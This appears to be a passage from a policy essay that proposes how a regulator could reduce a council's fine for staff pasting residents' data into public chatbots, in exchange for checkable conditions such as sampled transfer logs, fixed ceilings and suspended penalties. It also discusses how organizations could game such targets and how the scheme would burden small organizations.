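If regulators gave credit only for results, organizations could choose their own methods and would be rewarded for achieving what the public wants. But the organization often controls the measurement, and a block like Eindhoven's hides whatever staff still do on their own phones. The starting point also matters. A council that cuts improper uploads from 600 a month to 300 can show a bigger improvement than one that never had more than 50. Regulators should judge results against a fixed ceiling as well as the organization's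 own past.

Results also take months to arrive, long after the regulator has to decide on a penalty. A regulator can verify right away that an organization checked its logs and reported what it found, and can reduce the penalty accordingly. It can't yet verify a promise of future conduct, so it should give no credit for the promise until there is evidence that the organization has kept it.

### A council's three offers, rewritten as conditions

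Suppose a council with 2,000 office staff discovers that some have pasted residents' data into a public chatbot. It reports the breach and offers guidelines, an impact assessment and a training course. The regulator would otherwise fine it €200,000. The terms below are a proposal for what the regulator could ask in return for reducing the fine. They don't describe any regulator's current practice, and nobody has shown that the combination works.

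The regulator would first need a baseline. The council's logs for the month before the discovery record 6,000 transfers from work computers to public chatbots and private email accounts. Private email counts because an employee can send a file home and use a chatbot there. An outside reviewer reads a random 400 of the transfers and finds residents' data in 40 of them. The estimate for the month is therefore 600 transfers containing residents' data, with a margin of error from about 430 to 770.

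This works only if the council's security software kept copies of what staff sent. Many systems record only the address and size of each transfer. If the council's does too, the baseline has to be a cruder count of large transfers. The council should not leave public chatbots open for another month to get better data, because that would expose more residents.

Each of the three offers then becomes something that the regulator can check:

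| The council's offer | What it must do, and by when | How the regulator checks |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Within 7 days, block public chatbots on work computers and issue a one-page rule on what staff may do in the meantime | Tries to open several chatbots on 20 work computers picked at random |
| Impact assessment | Within 60 days, and before it signs a contract for an approved chatbot, publish an assessment that covers private phones and private email and names a manager responsible for each safeguard | Compares the dates and tests one of the safeguards |
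| Course | Within 90 days, open the approved chatbot only to staff who have passed a test, starting with half of the departments, chosen by lot | Compares test records with the list of accounts |

The schedule leaves staff without any chatbot for up to three months, which will tempt some of them to use one on their phones, but leaving the public chatbots open would be worse.

Training half of the departments first would let the regulator compare trained and untrained staff, but one council is too small to give a clear answer. If improper transfers fell to 100 a month, a sample of 400 from 2,000 transfers would contain only about 20 of them, or ten for each half of the staff, so only a very large effect of the course would be visible. Ten councils on the same terms could pool their results and learn much more.

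The conditions in the table are about what the council does, so the regulator also needs one about what the staff do. The reviewer repeats the sample after 6 and 12 months, in a month that the council doesn't know in advance, and the estimate at 12 months must be no higher than 150. If 2,000 transfers remain and the reviewer finds residents' data in 20 of 400, the estimate is 100, and the top of the margin of error, about 140, is also below the limit. The council publishes each estimate, along with the misuse it found itself.

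A council within the limit could still fail by chance. If the true number were 140 and the limit 150, a random sample would put the estimate above the limit about three times in ten. The regulator should take a second sample before it charges for a narrow miss.

The regulator should set the penalty for each breach at the start. The council might pay €50,000 now, with the other €150,000 suspended. Missing a deadline would cost it €15,000, and exceeding a ceiling €75,000. Missing logs or a false report would cost it everything that remains. With fixed amounts, the regulator doesn't have to open a new case for each broken promise, a point at which enforcement often stops. Where the law doesn't let a regulator suspend part of a fine, it could put similar terms into an enforceable undertaking.

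When a regulator fines a council, residents pay, including those whose data the staff exposed. The regulator could therefore also impose consequences on managers. It could require the chief executive to sign each report and present it at a public meeting, much as the second Facebook order made Mark Zuckerberg certify compliance personally. If the council exceeds a ceiling, the regulator could also suspend the approved chatbot until the council has explained the failure.

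The council would face no extra penalty for misuse that it finds and reports during the year. Only the outside sample would determine whether it met the ceiling, so its staff would have no reason to stop looking for misuse.

### Gaming the targets and the burden on small organizations

When money depends on a figure, people have a reason to manipulate it. The council might overstate its baseline to make the later fall look larger, which is why the outside reviewer works from old logs and the ceiling is a fixed number. It might switch off logging, so the penalty for missing logs has to be larger than the penalty for bad results. If the regulator used percentages, the council could lower the share of improper transfers by encouraging harmless ones. Doubling the traffic from 6,000 to 12,000 transfers, with 600 improper in both months, would cut the share from 10% to 5% without protecting any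 residents. It would not lower an estimate of the number of improper transfers.

A reviewer who is picked by the council and hopes to be hired again has a reason to interpret "residents' data" in the council's favor. The regulator should choose the reviewer, at the council's expense, and agree on the definition before sampling begins. PwC's favorable assessment of Facebook during the Cambridge Analytica episode also suggests that the reviewer should examine actual data transfers, not the council's description of its controls.

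Private phones remain the largest gap, since their use doesn't appear in the council's logs. An anonymous staff survey at the start and again after a year would give some idea of how much staff use AI on them. People may not answer truthfully, so their answers should carry no penalty. The regulator can use the survey to judge whether to doubt a good result in the logs.

Managers could also meet the ceiling by scaring staff away from AI altogether, including uses that help residents. The reports should therefore include how many staff use the approved chatbot. If both misuse and approved use fell sharply, the council would have reduced misuse by discouraging AI use in general, which may or may not be worthwhile.

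The cost is modest for a council of this size. If the reviewer needs three minutes for each transfer, three samples of 400 take 60 hours. At €100 an hour that is €6,000, excluding software. The employers in New South Wales typically spent far more on their safety undertakings.

A law center with eight employees may send only 40 documents a month that involved a chatbot, so collecting a sample of 400 would take ten months, and it may have no network logs. Small organizations matter here because many of the organizations sentenced in American courts had fewer than 50 employees. Under the US Sentencing Commission's manual, they can use simpler methods, such as training staff in informal meetings and monitoring them by regularly walking around the workplace, but they must show the same commitment to obeying the law as large organizations.

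The High Court took a similar view of the law center in the homeless man's case. It accepted that the center was an overstretched charity, but said this arguably made professional standards even more important. It referred the center's solicitor to the SRA over an inadequate response to warnings about the citations.

For an organization of that size, the regulator could reduce the scheme to three conditions. Staff use one approved chatbot, a supervisor checks every source in every document that goes to a court or client, and the regulator makes one unannounced visit within a year to pick ten documents and look up their sources. The supervisor's checks would take hours that a charity may not have. If it can't spare them, the regulator should instead require that its staff not use AI for legal research.
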